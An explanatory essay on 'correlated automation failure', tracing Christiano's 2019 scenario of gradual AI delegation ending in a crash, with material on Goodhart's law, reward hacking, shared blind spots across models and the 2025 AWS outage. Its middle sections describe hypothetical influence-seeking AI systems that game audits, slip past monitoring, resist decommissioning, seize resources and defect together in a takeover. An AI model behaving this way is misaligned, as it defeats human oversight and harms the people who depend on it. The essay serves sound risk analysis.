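# Correlated automation failure: the sudden ending of gradual AI delegation scenarios

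## Delegation, proxies and changing conditions

Correlated automation failure is a hypothetical catastrophe in which many automated systems fail in the same period because their failures are linked, after people have become unable to manage without them. The phrase comes from Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want, and the essay describes what he expected to happen if nobody solved it. Part I describes people's gradual loss of influence over a society increasingly run by automated systems, and Part II describes a crash. Christiano did not claim that the concerns in either part were new, and some of the underlying ideas come from economics and statistics.

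### Handing over work

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation goes wrong, defines delegation as giving a system the authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. A spell checker that underlines a word has no such authority, but a program that rewrites a letter and posts it does. Traditional automated systems had a fixed set of actions, whereas AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks of many steps) interpret loose instructions in ordinary language. An agent told to "deal with the overdue invoices" has to decide whom to chase and how hard.

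*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from merely splitting up work, because a delegator also assigns responsibility for the result. It classifies tasks by several properties, including how reversible they are. Discarding a drafted email has no lasting effect, but sending an email or deleting a database may do serious harm.

Delegation can become extensive even if nobody wants to surrender control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment and supply chains. They argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight will then lose ground to rivals that do not. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the same pressure leads firms to replace managers with AI because doing otherwise "courts immediate economic disadvantage",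 and people gradually lose control through small decisions that each save some time or money.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, worked out one version of this pressure as a formal model. Each of $N$ identical firms chooses what share of its workforce to replace with AI. Every automated task saves the firm an amount $s$, but it also removes an amount $\ell$ from the sector's sales, because laid-off workers spend less, and that loss spreads evenly over all the firms. A constant $k$ sets how quickly automation gets harder as a firm does more of it. As long as the resulting shares lie between none and all of the workforce, a firm that looks to its own profit automates the share

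$$\frac{s-\ell/N}{k},$$

while a common rate that maximized the profits of all the firms together would be $(s-\ell)/k$. The gap between the two grows with the number of competitors and disappears when there is only one firm. With the illustrative values that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose, firms in a very competitive market automate twice as much as would suit them collectively. Foresight does not help, since each firm does best by automating at its own rate whatever the others do.

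The harm in this model is lost consumer demand, so it shows nothing directly about safety. The structure seems to carry over, because a firm that gains the whole benefit of handing over authority and bears only a fraction of the risk will hand over too much. But the model also includes a remedy, a tax on each automated task equal to the loss the firm does not bear. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) reaches a similar result for individual users, whose sensible private choices to delegate add up to worse shared standards of knowledge if there are no institutional safeguards. Both papers are theoretical, and they give reasons to expect a race but leave open how strong it will be.

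Heavy dependence on AI is not yet a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists accumulated delegation as one possible route to permanent human disempowerment, but it uses that term only when people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of ever regaining it.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

People who delegate a task to an AI system need a way to tell whether it is doing the task well, and they usually choose something they can count. Such a measure is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Christiano's examples include persuading someone instead of helping them find out what is true, and reducing reported crimes instead of preventing crime.

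In the crime example, a city cannot observe crime directly, so it rewards a system for reducing the number of reports. Preventing burglaries reduces the number, but so does making the reporting form so long that victims give up halfway, an example Donald Hobson offered in the comments under Christiano's essay. Hobson found it reassuring because people would quickly notice the long form and forbid it, and the system would need many such corrections before it found a trick that nobody noticed. Christiano worries about the tricks that remain after many corrections. Machine learning lets people try an enormous number of strategies and keep whatever lowers the number of reports, and some of the strategies that survive will be ones that people failed to catch.

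A measure can lose credibility while the thing it measures improves, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement is real. Crime data in Washington, D.C., is a recent and politically contested example, though it did not involve AI. *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report* (2025) announced findings by the House Oversight Committee's Republican-led staff that the police chief, Pamela Smith, had pressured commanders to manipulate crime data. Smith denied any wrongdoing and House Democrats attacked the report, according to *13 DC police officers placed on leave following probe* (Lybrand, 2026). The thirteen officers were on leave after an internal investigation, though some were already on leave for other reasons. In July the city's inspector general described a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of the department's controls on crime data but did not indicate fraud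 or intent, according to *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* (Fields, 2026). Violence probably did fall, because the Justice Department figures in SAN's *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy* show homicides dropping from 274 in 2023 to 128 in 2025, and a killing is hard to relabel as a lesser crime.

Economists and AI researchers know the general pattern as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. In the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) puts this into a very simple model. Let $G$ be the true goal and $M$ the measure, with

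$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the discrepancy between them. Anyone who searches for very high values of $M$ will find some cases where $G$ is high and some where only $\xi$ is. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, huge discrepancies almost never occur and the search does little damage. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are commoner than extreme successes, so the very best scores come mostly from error. Among those top scores $M$ and $G$ are then negatively correlated, and pushing the measure higher makes things worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes an intermediate regime as well, in which the correlation fades to zero and further optimization is merely useless.

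This is why the amount of searching matters. A police chief who tries five ideas will probably stay in the ordinary range, where fewer reports mostly mean less crime, while a system that tries five million may reach the tail. Whether the errors in real proxies have thick tails is an empirical question, and the answer will vary by proxy.

Small experiments on language models show a measure diverging from the goal it stands for. Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. In an experiment in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the proxy reward under standard training levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, while the true reward improved early and then collapsed. The paper's proposed method, which keeps training close to a trusted direction, delayed the proxy's runaway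 growth and kept the true reward higher. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models in simple grid worlds earned high visible reward but did poorly on hidden safety objectives, even without training on the task, and reinforcement learning did not correct this. The researchers in these experiments know the true reward and can compare it with the proxy, whereas a city has only the reports.

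### When conditions change

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. The proxy may correlate imperfectly with the goal; it may track the goal in the ordinary range but diverge from it at extremes; it may correlate with the goal without affecting it; or an adversary may game it. The paper singles out the failure at extremes as especially worrying, because an optimizer can then behave very differently in different contexts with little or no warning.

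That concern leads to distribution shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained or tested in. Suppose a supermarket lets a program order its bread. The program learned from three years of sales, and in an ordinary week it orders better than the manager did. Then a blizzard is forecast and customers clear the shelves by noon. Nothing like this appears in the program's data. Depending on its design, it may treat the day's sales as a fluke and order the usual amount, or extrapolate from them and order far too much bread, which arrives when everyone is snowed in. The program is working as it did the week before, when its orders were right, and no component has broken. A person who remembers the last storm could correct the order, but the shop may no longer employ one.

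Optimization can make a proxy unreliable even when outside conditions stay the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a high proxy reward goes along with genuine quality early in training. Continued optimization can then push a model into unfamiliar territory, where the proxy stops tracking quality and superficial marks of quality dominate the score.

Alignment researchers also distinguish a badly chosen objective, called outer misalignment, from an unintended one that a system acquires in training. John Maxwell, another commenter under Christiano's essay, gave the example of a program in a simulated boat race that was rewarded for picking up power-ups. It did this very well but did not complete the race properly, because the objective was wrong.

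Inner misalignment can arise even when the objective is right, because training selects for behaviour that scores well and different aims may produce the same behaviour. In the same discussion, Vlad Mikulik said roughly that the goal an agent must score well on to survive selection need not be the goal it pursues. A warehouse robot might earn reward for reaching a green door that always stands at the end of the corridor. A robot that heads for green doors and one that heads for the ends of corridors will earn identical scores, but if somebody moves the door, the second robot will go to the wrong place. Inner misalignment can therefore stay hidden as long as conditions stay the same, whereas people can in principle spot a bad objective under ordinary conditions by checking the things they actually care about. Christiano tied the distinction to his two parts, writing in the comments that the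 only problem in Part I is specifying goals. He thought that only inner misalignment should make anyone fear an AI system that kills everyone.

### A slide without a breaking point

In Part I of *What failure looks like*, companies, investors, police forces and legislatures rely more and more on systems that optimize measurable proxies, and for a while people do get richer. Over time the proxies stop tracking what they stood for. Companies profit mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and people feel safe because complaints are suppressed and failures hidden. At first people notice, improve the measures and add ad hoc restrictions. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to fix by reasoning, so the fixes also come from trial and error, again with a measurable target, and millions of optimizers together work against any large repair. States that slow down fall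 behind economically and militarily. Much of the public vaguely senses that something has gone wrong, while intellectual elites remain unsure whether it has. There may never be a "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

Several early readers doubted that this situation would be new or would last. Tobias Baumann objected that human organizations already pursue what they can easily measure, and that a sufficiently general AI should be able to optimize goals that are hard to measure. Christiano answered that he was describing the most likely failure, not a necessary feature of AI. Carl Shulman thought the intermediate state was unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage, and people who had lost the power to undo it would soon lose almost everything. Christiano granted that an observer might find the whole period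 "pretty brief". The decline is gradual in the sense that nobody can point to the step that mattered, but it need not take decades.

Christiano's scenario begins with many AI systems in broad use, and people come to depend on them through ordinary commercial and political decisions. He contrasted this with the older picture of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful system surprises its makers and rapidly overpowers everyone.

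Christiano thought human influence could dwindle gradually until none remained, but the second half of his essay describes a sudden end. In it, systems that behave well only while good behaviour serves their own influence become entrenched and bring on a "rapid phase transition" to a world where humans totally lose control. The drifting proxies and increasingly difficult repairs in Part I explain why nobody stops the gradual decline, but not why a large share of automated systems would stop working or stop obeying within a short period. Either the gradual premises already contain a reason for a sudden end, or the crash depends on assumptions that Part I does not supply.

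## What Christiano's 2019 essay says about the sudden ending

Unlike Part I, Part II of *What failure looks like* depends on influence-seeking systems, which behave well only while doing so serves their own influence. Christiano explains how such systems might arise and why people might fail to remove them, then describes the crash.

### How training could select for influence

Christiano begins with organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies, which all tend to expand their own influence. Anything that does so can come to dominate a large system unless competitors or a deliberate effort hold it back. A growth-obsessed company can do this even if nobody designed it to be that way. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on *What failure looks like*, thought that some existing algorithms already worked this way, because an algorithm that gains influence attracts people's attention, which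 gives it more influence.

Such patterns can also arise in machine learning. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do. Training searches through policies and adjusts the ones that score well, and developers eventually deploy the results. Christiano expected this search to reach policies that understand the world in detail and can adapt their behaviour to specific goals. A policy aimed at influence would then score well, because doing so would lead people to deploy and consult it. A policy aimed only at the intended task would also score well, so the scores would not distinguish the two, just as they did not distinguish the two warehouse robots.

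Four years later Erich Grunewald found this argument slightly circular. He pointed out that training responds to effects on the score, and asked why effects on a system's influence should matter. Christiano replied with the example of a competent policy whose very long-run goal is paperclips. It could reason that it should get a low loss now (loss is the error that training reduces) to get paperclips later. It would then get a low loss, and training could select it. So training need not reward an interest in influence directly, because a competent policy with almost any long-range aim has a reason to score well.

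John Maxwell raised a different doubt, citing a boat-race program that collected power-ups instead of racing properly. If doing well on the intended task were the best way to gain influence, he argued, the boat should have finished the race to fool its supervisors. Christiano answered that he was mostly worried about influence-seeking behaviour that emerges inside a system through selection, with randomness at the lowest level, rather than about a system that finds influence useful for reaching a goal its developers specified.

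Maxwell then recognized a new framing of the "daemon" idea, and Wei Dai suggested that Christiano mention the connection in the essay. The introduction does call Part II "an instance of optimization daemons". A daemon is an optimizer that arises inside another optimization process and has its own aim. The usual example is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who care about many other things. Daemons are the only precursor of Part II that Christiano names, and a later reviewer, niplav, wished he had linked to earlier work. Another reviewer, orthonormal, recalled with some hesitation that the later term "mesa-optimization" also came out of Christiano's talk of daemons.

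Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would produce an influence-seeking policy instead of one that just does the job, and he gives an argument on each side. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target, so influence-seeking policies may be more common among all possible policies. But training modifies successful policies a little at a time instead of drawing them at random, and a policy might come to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to earn a good score.

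Christiano thought that this reassurance might not last. If a sophisticated policy still has a slightly wrong idea of the goal, training could improve its score by correcting that idea. Training could do so just as well by making the policy a little more interested in influence, which would give it a reason to do whatever scores well. He concluded that influence-seeking behaviour was very plausible "by default". He also thought it possible, though less likely, that training would produce it almost every time, even if developers tried hard to prevent it. The essay offers no experimental evidence for these judgements, and the distinctive features of its ending all depend on them.

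### Why people might fail to remove them

Christiano argues that if operators who suspect some AI systems of seeking influence give more authority to the ones that seem well behaved, then seeming well behaved becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeking system. Suppose a hospital network runs forty scheduling programs, two of which seek influence, and lets the ten with the best audit records take over purchasing as well. The two have the strongest reason to look good in an audit. If both are among the ten, selecting by audit record has raised the share of influence-seeking programs from a twentieth of the schedulers to a fifth of the purchasers.

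Christiano calls efforts to suppress influence-seeking behaviour "immune systems", and he argues that they work only while the suppressor has some advantage in knowledge over the system it watches. If AI systems come to reason better than people, people will not keep that advantage on their own and will have to automate the suppression. If they rely heavily on machine learning for this, they will train the suppressing systems by the same kind of process that produced the systems being watched, and some of the suppressing systems may seek influence too.

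This risk does not depend on the details of current training methods. Engineers who improve an automated company by trial and error are also running a search, which could produce an influence-seeking pattern in the company as a whole that belongs to no single program. In end-to-end training, a single objective shapes an entire system at once. Christiano thought that doing less of it might help by letting people understand more of the system's reasoning. But he also thought that once influence-seeking patterns existed, a messy economy of many interacting parts would give them more opportunities.

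Several readers were less pessimistic about suppressing influence-seeking. Tobias Baumann pointed out that companies and other organizations regularly seek influence, and that societies can usually keep them in check to some degree. Jan Kulveit, who later worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that influence-seeking may take more computation than simply doing the task, so penalizing computation during training would partly suppress it. He guessed that something similar helps keep human minds stable, but did not know whether it would work at any scale.

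Christiano's comments under *What failure looks like* also qualify the argument that a guard must be as capable as the system it watches. He wrote that most plausible ways for a system to tamper with the cameras people use to check on it pass through intermediate stages, and that a weaker AI could notice the hints. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late.

### From occasional failures to the crash

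At first, influence-seeking systems look like good products. They make money for their owners, and they give reasonable policy advice, which leads more people to consult them. From time to time one fails badly. Christiano imagines an automated corporation that takes the money and runs, and a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and resists decommissioning after somebody detects its bad behaviour.

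Christiano thought people would probably understand the general danger but find it hard to say how large it is, and that precautions might be expensive. They might not respond until they got a warning shot, a failure small enough to survive and clear enough to prompt action. But if they were good at fixing small failures, they might never get a medium-sized one.

Society grows more dependent on the systems until it could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure. Before then, people could restore order and replace an influence-seeking system that misbehaved. Once recovery is impossible, such a system has more to gain from controlling influence after the catastrophe than from continuing to "play nice" with existing institutions, so its behaviour can change even if its aims do not.

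Christiano expected the crash to come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A crisis can provide the local shock that sets off the crash, and it would also be the first moment when recovery is impossible. A country that could manage without its automated systems in an ordinary year may be unable to do so in the week after an earthquake. If dependence on these systems rises slowly while the ability to cope without them drops sharply in every crisis, dependence will usually first become too great during one.

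The crash might begin when a few automated systems fail in response to the shock and make the disturbance larger. This would push more systems away from the conditions they were trained in, and they would start failing too. People would make things worse out of fear and because the incentives that normally guide them had broken down. Christiano doubted that unaided humans could withstand this unless they had made a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines.

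Christiano acknowledged that the immediate results might be hard to tell from the collapse of some other complex system, or from a war, since many people would probably sympathize with the AI systems. He thought the important difference was that people recover from an ordinary accident and rebuild, whereas here they would be left with powerful influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to get rid of.

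The essay also includes a version with no visible catastrophe. Police forces, bureaucracies and armies become so automated that humans control them through a complicated system with many parts. One day military leaders issue an order and it has no effect. They may panic and react strongly, but their reaction may run into the same problem. Christiano thought influence-seeking systems could also take over legally or by manipulation, and he considered any precise version of the catastrophe highly unlikely.

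### Three mechanisms in one ending

Christiano explains the failure differently at different points in this ending. In the passage about incentives, the systems work well and stop cooperating. In the passage about the cascade, they leave their training distribution and malfunction. In the story of the military order, nothing seems to malfunction. He does not separate these explanations or say how they would combine, though he had little need to in a sketch of a catastrophe. But they require different assumptions, so the question of whether the ending follows from gradual delegation needs a separate answer for each. The following names and definitions are not Christiano's.

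- Correlated breakdown: many automated systems malfunction in the same period because conditions have moved outside those they were trained or tested under, and none of them is pursuing an aim against its operators.
- Correlated defection: many automated systems that had cooperated because cooperation served their aims stop cooperating in the same period, because it no longer does.
- Loss of command: the people nominally in charge give orders that the institutions under them do not carry out, although nothing visibly breaks.

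Breakdown and defection are distinguished by their causes. Loss of command is only a result, which could have more than one cause.

Suppose several cities dispatch ambulances with programs from different companies. A flood closes the low bridges, and drivers abandon the roads along the river. The programs have learned that empty roads are fast, so they send every ambulance to the river. This is an example of correlated breakdown. The programs gain nothing from stranding the ambulances, and they dispatch as well as before once the bridges reopen.

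Suppose dozens of property firms let AI agents hold their customers' deposits. For years the agents pay out on time and cope with plenty of network failures. Then a cyberattack leaves the banks unable to trace or reverse transfers, and within hours agents at many of the firms move the deposits into accounts that only the agents can access. They carry out the transfers competently, in conditions much like those they handled before. This is correlated defection because the relevant change is that nobody can take the money back.

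In the last, harder case, a defence ministry orders its border units to pull back. The automated system that arranges fuel and transport acknowledges the order, but the next morning the units are still there. Meals still arrive and repairs continue. The ministry repeats the order, with the same result. This is by definition a loss of command, but its cause is unclear. A month earlier, attackers had been sending forged orders, and engineers trained the system to hold back anything unusual. Nobody has ordered a withdrawal for eleven years, so the system may be malfunctioning by treating a real order as a forgery. Alternatively, the system may have a larger role while the units stay at the border and be acting to keep that role.

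The ministry could send the order through a channel that the system trusts completely. If the units still did not move, a mistaken filter would be a poor explanation. If they moved, that would support the mistaken-filter explanation without proving it, because an influence-seeking system might obey at that point to avoid exposure. The system's behaviour during the incident may therefore not settle the matter, and the ministry would need evidence about what caused that behaviour.

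### What proxies can and cannot explain

Only correlated breakdown could clearly arise from proxy optimizers alone, meaning systems like those in Part I that pursue only a flawed measure. The ambulance programs are an example. By definition, proxy optimizers alone cannot produce correlated defection, because a defecting system must have been cooperating to serve some other aim.

Loss of command is less straightforward. A proxy optimizer might well fail to carry out an order that would worsen its measured results, or falsely report that it had carried the order out. But in Christiano's version the leaders notice, respond strongly and fail again. People could fairly easily check whether a unit has moved and make that the new measure, which would push systems that only optimized measures to obey. The millions of optimizers that obstruct large reforms in Part I come close to the resistance the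 story needs, but their obstruction builds up slowly and doesn't explain why orders would stop working on one particular day. Perhaps only the discovery is sudden, and the leaders lost control years before they gave an order that tested it.

The distinction between a proxy optimizer and an influence-seeking system is blurred. Christiano wrote that there is no "clean line" between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that "isn't even pursuing the proxy". For example, his law enforcement system might be rewarded for keeping complaints low and resist being shut down. It might have learned that complaints would rise in its absence, and be pursuing the proxy to an absurd length. Or it might have kept complaints low only to stay in charge. In either case, its resistance would look the same to the officers who came to switch it off.

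If the operators replace the measure with a better one, a proxy optimizer will change its behaviour to suit. An influence-seeking system will also satisfy the new measure but keep the same aim, so the change will not have fixed the problem. A correlated breakdown among proxy optimizers may kill a great many people, but the systems would not be working to prevent a recovery. Such a breakdown would cause a permanent loss of control only if it did so much damage that people could not rebuild, or if it gave power to something else that kept it.

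### How readers understood the ending

In March 2019 Vox published an article about the essay. Carl Shulman, who attributed the article to Dylan Matthews, objected to it in the comments under *What failure looks like*. By his account, the article described people relying on AI systems whose failure leads to a massive social breakdown, after which machines that are good at persuading people are still giving advice. That version includes the correlated breakdown but leaves out the conflict between the systems and people.

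Shulman thought the article also got the meaning of "influence" wrong. Its examples were a startup that needs to influence investors and a campaigner who needs to influence members of Congress. Christiano meant something closer to natural selection. Systems that try to increase in power and numbers tend to do so, and if they could gain more by fighting people than by serving them, they would have a reason to fight.

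Shulman partly blamed Christiano, because he thought this kind of phrasing "systematically misleads readers" into imagining a catastrophe without robot armies, when in fact AI systems would end up controlling or creating military force that humanity could not overcome. Christiano agreed that the article was mistaken, and said that Part II "really is more like Terminator" than Part I. He thought "influence" had probably given people the wrong idea, since he had meant it to include control of the military, but he still preferred it to "power", which he found less specific and more likely to start an argument about definitions. He also corrected the article's suggestion that the danger lay in AI systems becoming worse at their intended goals, explaining that the problem was that influence-seeking systems would eventually come into conflict with people and might be much more capable than them.

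Christiano resisted putting the armies at the centre. He argued that failure would come soon after it became possible, and that humanity could fail more easily than by uniting and losing a clean war. He worried that talk of such a war would make unity look like a solution when it could only buy time. Shulman accepted that AI systems might act earlier and use other tools, but still thought readers would understand the outcome better if they knew who ended up controlling the means of force. Christiano then granted that there had been a miscommunication about the end state and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, but he stood by what he had said about the ignored military order.

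Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether armies were important. She could easily imagine a takeover mostly through persuasion, in which AI systems physically eliminated people only once they were in control and most of the violence was between humans. Her scenario and Shulman's may look very different as they happen, but in both the systems act against people, while in a correlated breakdown no system acts against people.

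Zack Davis, who nominated the essay for a review of the best posts of 2019, wrote that he had not really understood Part II at first. He came to see it as the classic "treacherous turn" happening "piecemeal across Society in different systems". In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough to win.

Daniel Kokotajlo had already matched the essay, step by step, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version. Gaming the tests corresponds to covert preparation, the change of incentives to the turn itself, and the ignored order to the takeover. In this reading, the people who used to be in charge experience a successful defection as a loss of command.

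The treacherous turn fits Christiano's account of incentives very well, but it does not explain the cascade, in which systems fail because conditions are unfamiliar. It also requires many separate systems to turn at about the same time, a problem a single AI would not have. niplav called Part II a "collective treacherous turn" and was sceptical that the systems could coordinate it. Richard Ngo and Wei Dai had argued over much the same question.

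Ben Pace's 2020 summary cut the essay to half its length and the comments to less than a tenth of theirs. Pace renamed the two parts "failure by loss of control" and "failure by enemy action". The first label refers to the gradual decline in Part I, not to the loss of command described above. Some readers complained that the second sounded like an attack by malicious humans, but Pace had chosen it because he took Part II to be about agents that work for people and then act against them. He also stated the contrast in timing more firmly than Christiano had, saying that capabilities would increase gradually but the turn against people would be "fairly sudden and binary", without a clear signal beforehand.

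Ngo later went back to the essay to quote its examples of influence-seeking agents, and found them too vague to use. He couldn't tell from the sentences about the cascade exactly what the automated systems would be doing, or which shocks people could recover from. He asked whether AI systems would need to control armies for the failure to be permanent, or whether basic infrastructure would be enough, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one by one. Rohin Shah agreed that the essay had little concrete detail, but still considered Part II a good abstract description of what he was working to prevent. Ngo came to think the scenario less likely.

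## Why separate systems might fail at the same time

Christiano's crash requires many automated systems to fail within a short period. This would be extremely unlikely if the systems had nothing in common, but systems from different organizations often have a lot in common. Even a small shared weakness can make a joint failure far more likely without making any single system less reliable.

### A small common cause

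Suppose ten automated systems run ten essential services, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is

$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}.$$

On average, a country would wait roughly 600 million times the present age of the universe for that to happen.

Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failure probability comes from a single event that hits all ten, such as a fault in a service they all use. This is a common cause, one fault or event that makes several systems fail directly. Reliability engineers, who developed this calculation for nuclear plants, write the shared fraction as $\beta$ and call the method the beta-factor model. If $p$ is each system's monthly chance of failing and $n$ is the number of systems, then

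$$P(\text{all } n \text{ fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^n.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $p = 0.01$ and $n = 10$, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about $3.5 \times 10^{-21}$. The ten systems now fail together in about 1 month in 1,000, or once in 83 years. Each system still fails in about 1% of months, so an inspector testing them one at a time would notice no difference.

Extra backups barely help, because the common cause affects every system. Two systems would fail together with probability 0.00108, and a thousand with probability 0.001. Reducing common-cause failures from a tenth of all failures to a hundredth would help more, but all the systems would still fail together in 1 month in 10,000.

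The value of $\beta$ here is illustrative. Engineers can estimate it for pumps and valves from decades of maintenance records, but no comparable record exists for advanced AI systems. The model also ignores how long failures last and how close together they occur, although ten failures in one afternoon are harder to manage than ten spread over a month. It leaves out failures that spread from one system to another, and systems that choose to stop cooperating.

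The beta-factor model also assumes, for simplicity, that the common cause hits either every system or none. Suppose instead that one month in a hundred brings a crisis in which each system has an even chance of failing, and that in ordinary months the chance is about half a percent. Each system still fails in about 1% of months overall. All ten fail together in about 1 month in 100,000, and seven or more fail together in about 1 month in 600. In the beta-factor model, both figures are about 1 month in 1,000. A country that lost seven of its ten essential services might be in nearly as much trouble as one that lost them all, so the simple model can understate the danger as well as overstate it.

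### Shared base models and training data

Many AI products share a base model, a large general-purpose model that a company trains once at great expense and then adapts to many tasks. This often involves fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of each task. An insurer's claims program and a bank's complaints program can therefore run on the same base model, and if that model misreads a certain kind of document, both programs probably will too.

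Researchers call widespread reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a region that plants a single variety of wheat and can lose the whole harvest to one disease. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed it with a model of firms that rank job applicants. They found that firms can do worse as a group when they all use one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the separate judgements it replaces. When firms judge separately, one may spot a good applicant whom another overlooked. This harm occurs without any shock, so it is a steady loss of quality and not a crash.

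Using different models should help if the models really differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so the study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

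On Helm, each question has three wrong answers, so two models that both erred at random would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which offer ten choices, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, more often gave the same wrong answer, but this explained only part of the effect. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a company raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a design by about 8, but pairs of average accuracy that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions both got wrong. On Helm, the figure was 99.9% for a Google model and a model from the company Writer. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two, and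 a customer who bought both as a precaution would have gained very little protection.

More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the study controlled for company and design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure,

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

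Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, weighted by the probability each gives to each answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of zero means the models agree no more than chance would produce. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

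Overlapping training data is a plausible cause, since developers draw on much of the same public text and a common misconception in it could reach many models. Neither study isolated its effect. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Their preliminary analysis also suggested that a different model design might not restore diversity.

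Some of the agreement may be less worrying than it looks. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may tend to give those. A mistake in the answer key could also make errors appear to coincide, because good models would give the same right answer and the benchmark would mark them all wrong. Accurate models also make fewer errors, so two of them may be wrong together less often even if a larger share of their errors coincide. The correlation mainly matters when one model is used as a backup or check for another, because the second model will catch fewer mistakes than its accuracy suggests.

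These studies give good evidence that models share blind spots, but they used exam questions, so they are weak evidence of how often a shared blind spot would disable a real service. Kim and colleagues came a little closer to real use by simulating a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so their rejections were not necessarily all mistakes.

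In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Among firms that used language models, those that all shared one randomly chosen model did worst, and those that used the latest model from each of several companies did best. The latest models were more correlated than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Firms that want the best available model may therefore end up with similar ones, and competition would then increase correlation as well as delegation.

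Related models can also pick up each other's traits. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same base model, the student, on those lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training, although the lists contained nothing about animals. Teachers that had learned to give harmful answers passed on that tendency too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

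Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so a fault could spread across related products without appearing in any text a person might check. But the owl experiments concerned stated preferences and harmful answers, and they do not show that a long-term aim would spread the same way.

AI products built on the same base model could break down together or defect together. They could all malfunction in the same unfamiliar conditions because of a shared blind spot. If training made the base model seek influence, the products might seek it too, and a single event could give them all a reason to stop cooperating. Overlapping training data also makes separate models more likely to break down together, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to defect together, because two models can make the same factual mistakes without having the same aims.

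### Shared measures

Systems with different base models and different data may still optimize the same proxy. Suppose six banks buy loan-approval programs from six different companies, and every bank judges its program by how few borrowers miss a payment in the first year. While house prices are rising, borrowers who run short of money can refinance, so the programs learn to approve people who can repay only as long as prices keep rising. When prices fall, loans at all six banks go bad within a few months, because every program learned to approve loans that do well in the first year but aren't sound.

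Separate systems can break down together when they rely on the same measure and face the same change in conditions. Regulators can make this more likely by requiring a whole industry to report the same figure, though a common figure also makes firms easier to compare. A bank that tracked what would happen to its borrowers if prices fell might notice the problem early, but it would have to turn down business its competitors were accepting.

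Proxy optimizers alone cannot defect, but a shared proxy could help influence-seeking systems spread. If all six banks gave more authority to the programs that scored best on the same test, and none could find out why a program scored well, an influence-seeking program could pass that test at every bank.

### Shared suppliers and inputs

Systems that share no software may still depend on the same supplier. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage, disrupted Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, Ring doorbells and many other services.

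Amazon traced the outage to the automation that maintains the internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service, in its northern Virginia region. Three copies of one program did this job independently, so that the others could carry on if one failed. One copy fell behind and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy was clearing out old lists at the time and deleted the one just written. The database no longer had a working address, and the automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to fix it by hand. Other AWS services that relied on the database also had problems, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

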